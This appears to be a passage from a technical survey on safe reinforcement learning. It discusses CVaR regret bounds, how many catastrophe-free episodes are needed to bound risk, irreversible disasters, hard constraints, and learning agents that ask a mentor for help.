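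Much of this harm comes from the bonus, which treats a failure rate near τ as still possible even when the arm has failed on every pull. Baudry and colleagues' optimal rate for bandits corresponds to fewer than three pulls of the catastrophic arm at either tolerance, but their theorem applies only in the limit of many episodes.

An agent that has to learn from its own experience can't avoid the first disaster. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept this in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* and try to limit how often the agent takes unsafe actions. In their simplest algorithm, the agent permanently drops an action the first time it causes damage. Each unsafe action then causes damage at most once, and the agent never drops a perfectly safe one. But if an action causes damage with probability 0.0001, the agent needs 10,000 tries on average to find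 out that it is unsafe. If the agent tries ten actions equally often, this takes about 100,000 episodes.

If a small rate of damage is acceptable, a single damaging event no longer shows that an action is unsafe, so Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test that drops an action once the evidence against it is strong enough. Requiring less evidence removes unsafe actions sooner but also discards more safe ones.

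### The tail of the regret

Regret also varies between learning runs, because an agent that happens to see misleading data may keep a poor policy for longer. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) apply CVaR to this variation in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*. They treat a whole run of K episodes as one outcome and average the regret over the worst fraction ρ of runs. Runs differ in the data the agent sees and in the problem it faces, which is drawn from a prior distribution. Within each run, regret is still measured in mean return.

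A learner with a regret of 100 in every run has the same expected regret as one with a regret of 10,000 in one run in 100 and zero in the rest. At ρ = 0.01, the CVaR of regret is 100 for the first learner and 10,000 for the second.

With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the paper's upper bound has a leading term of order H√(SAK) · log(1/ρ) for any prior. The proof uses a version of UCBVI whose regret exceeds a known limit with probability at most δ. Regret cannot exceed KH, so the average regret over the worst fraction ρ of runs is at most the known limit plus KHδ/ρ. Setting δ = ρ/(KH) makes the second term 1, and the known limit grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. A family of three-state problems gives a lower bound of order H√(AK log(1/ρ)).

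Lowering ρ from 0.05 to 0.0001 only triples log(1/ρ), whereas the same change in τ multiplies √(1/τ) by 22. An algorithm needs only somewhat stronger evidence before rejecting an action to make bad runs rarer, but it can't estimate the worst returns until those rare returns occur.

Related work on bandits shows that the logarithm is partly unavoidable. Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund (2026), in *Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems*, prove that the CVaR of regret over T pulls of two arms with normally distributed rewards is at least c√T in the worst case. The factor c levels off at about 0.19 as ρ approaches 0, so this bound doesn't show that rarer runs are worse. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) strengthens the bound to the order of √(AT log(1/ρ)) for any number of arms A when T is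 large.

A small tail in the distribution of regret across runs does not mean that catastrophes are rare. An agent that always takes the gamble with p = 0.0001 has a mean return of 0.9999, which is more than the sure 0.9, so its regret in mean return is zero in every run, including those with catastrophes. Conversely, an agent with low expected CVaR regret may have a few very bad learning runs.

The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. Applying the same proof step to Chen's theorem with δ = ρ/K bounds the average CVaR regret over the worst fraction ρ of runs, because CVaR regret is at most K. The bound is Chen's expression with a larger logarithm, plus 1. This result is inferred from the two proofs, and neither paper states it.

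### What a clean record can rule out

If a catastrophe has probability p in each episode, the probability of n episodes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n episodes without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n. After 10,000 such episodes the limit is 0.0003, three times the rate in the gamble above. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 takes 30,000 episodes.

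When every return is 0 or 1, n clean episodes show with the same confidence that the CVaR is at least 1 − 3/(nτ). A lower bound of 0.9 requires 30/τ clean episodes, which is 600 at τ = 0.05 and 300,000 at τ = 0.0001.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no participant in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are, since 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate.

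Self-driving cars show how much testing the rule can require. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate with 95% confidence a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to cover the distance.

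A learning agent's record is even less informative, because the rule holds only if all n episodes use the same policy. Thousands of clean episodes with earlier policies may be weak evidence about the latest one. The relevant n can also be smaller than the number of episodes. If the delivery robot passed a certain stairwell in only 300 of 10,000 clean episodes, the upper limit on its chance of falling there is 1% per visit.

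### Disasters that end the run

The regret bounds assume that the agent starts each episode afresh. Under this assumption, a robot that falls down the stairs loses the rest of that episode and begins the next one undamaged. If the fall actually destroys the robot, the robot also loses every later episode, and the bounds don't count this loss.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Its first choice is permanent, so further data can't help. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, and the agent picks action 1 with probability q. Its expected regret over T steps is (1 − q)T if action 1 is the good one and qT if action 2 is. At least one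 of these is T/2 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

Some definitions of regret avoid this result by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state. An agent in Hell then counts as optimal, because every action there is equally bad.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines agents that meet a standard of this kind in every computable environment. To be sure of becoming optimal, such an agent must keep trying everything. The paper proves that, unless the environment allows near-maximal reward forever, any given event eventually either happens or becomes something the agent can never bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself.

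Their theorem covers agents in a much broader class of environments than finite MDPs, and it doesn't concern CVaR. But CVaR-UCBVI, like those agents, learns by trying actions whose consequences it doesn't know. It can recover when those actions turn out badly only because each episode starts afresh.

### Changing environments and losses of unknown size

The bounds also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same from one episode to the next. Suppose the robot has crossed a walkway safely 100,000 times, and then ice raises the chance of a fall from zero to 1%. Because the algorithm pools all its data, its estimate takes another 100,000 crossings, and about 1,000 falls, to reach half the true rate. Giving old data less weight would speed this up but leave the agent with fewer effective observations of rare events. The 3/n rule has the same weakness, because summer episodes without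 a fall aren't evidence about winter.

Finally, the bounds assume that returns lie in a known range. If the designer gives both a late delivery and a fatal accident a return of 0, the agent treats them as equally bad. The designer can correct the ranking without changing τ by giving the catastrophe a lower return. At p = 0.0001 and τ = 0.05, a return of −49 for the catastrophe lowers the gamble's CVaR to 0.9, equal to the sure return. But the range of returns is then 50 instead of 1, so the leading term requires 2,500 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. Lowering τ to 0.001 instead would produce the same tie and require 50 times as many.

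If losses are unbounded, no fixed number of episodes is enough. A loss of size x with probability τ/x lowers the CVaR by about 1, however large x is. At τ = 0.05 and x = 1,000,000, the agent sees such a loss on average once in 20 million episodes, and the average wait grows in proportion to x.

### Simulators and prior knowledge

A simulator can produce rare hazards on demand. Suppose a cart blocks a corridor with probability 0.001 per episode, and the robot hits a blocking cart with probability 0.1. Seeing 100 collisions takes about a million real episodes, but only about 1,000 simulated ones if every simulation includes a cart. The designer then multiplies the simulated collision rate by the real frequency of carts, which a camera can measure without the robot entering the corridor.

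An error in that frequency causes a proportional error in the estimated collision rate. If carts are ten times as common as the designer believes, collisions will be ten times as common as estimated. The simulator must also reproduce how the robot behaves near a cart and, like targeted sampling in policy-gradient training, it can't reveal a hazard that its designer left out. GlobalSpec's account of the driving study lists simulators, accelerated testing, scenario testing, mathematical modelling and pilot studies as supplements to road tests.

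Prior knowledge can prevent disasters during learning. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe two algorithms that satisfy safety constraints not specified in advance. Both start with a policy safer than the constraints require, and need periodic resets and observed safety costs.

The margin between the known policy's catastrophe rate and the rate the constraint allows limits how fast such an agent can explore. Suppose the constraint allows an average of one catastrophe per 10,000 episodes and the known policy causes one per 20,000. If an untested policy might cause a catastrophe every time, the agent can use it in only about one episode in 20,000 and still be sure of meeting the constraint. A catastrophe can still happen, because the constraint limits only the average rate.

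### Hard constraints

*Saute RL* (2022) instead requires the safety constraint to hold with probability one. It adds the remaining safety budget to the state, much as CVaR methods add the remaining budget for returns, and makes the cost infinite once that budget runs out. Any policy with a finite expected cost therefore satisfies the constraint with probability one. The constraint doesn't depend on τ, and other outcomes can't offset a rare catastrophe as they can in an average.

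That guarantee applies to a policy that solves the problem, not to the agent's behaviour while it learns. Castellano and colleagues also impose constraints with probability one, and they note that unsafe events during training are unavoidable without a model. In an MDP, their agent learns which state-action pairs can lead to damage separately from which ones earn reward. It finds the unsafe pairs in a finite expected number of steps, but it takes longer when damage appears long after the action that caused it.

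A constraint of this kind may also be impossible to satisfy. If every route carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall, no policy avoids falls with probability one. The designer then has to choose how much risk to allow, just as they have to choose τ.

### Asking for help

An agent that can ask a mentor what to do can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its overall chance of survival. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The goal is for this regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows, whereas a bound of order √K allows total regret to grow without limit.

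Having a mentor isn't enough to keep the agent safe. The paper proves that if the agent asks for help in a vanishing fraction of steps, its regret can approach 1 even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests for help, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. In this construction, each step with a wrong guess adds an average risk of up to about 1 in 40,000. At that maximum, if half the guesses are wrong, the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 80,000.

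The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm and asks for help at random times. It also asks whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. If each situation is described by n numbers, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms.

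With n = 1 and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 requests. With n = 10, they give a regret of about 0.5 and more than 700,000 requests. Reducing that regret to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice only when a few numbers are enough to judge which situations are alike.

An agent with a job to do must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions while asking for help less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can, under similar assumptions and without resets. They measure regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into Hell keeps adding regret at every later step.

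Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, also leaves exploration to a mentor, and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. However, it relies on Bayesian inference over possible environments, which is intractable in complex settings.

None of these help-seeking methods uses CVaR. The agent learns from what the mentor does, so the mentor's choices, rather than τ, determine how much risk is acceptable. If the mentor takes the gamble with p = 0.0001, an agent that copies the mentor perfectly has no regret and the same chance of catastrophe.
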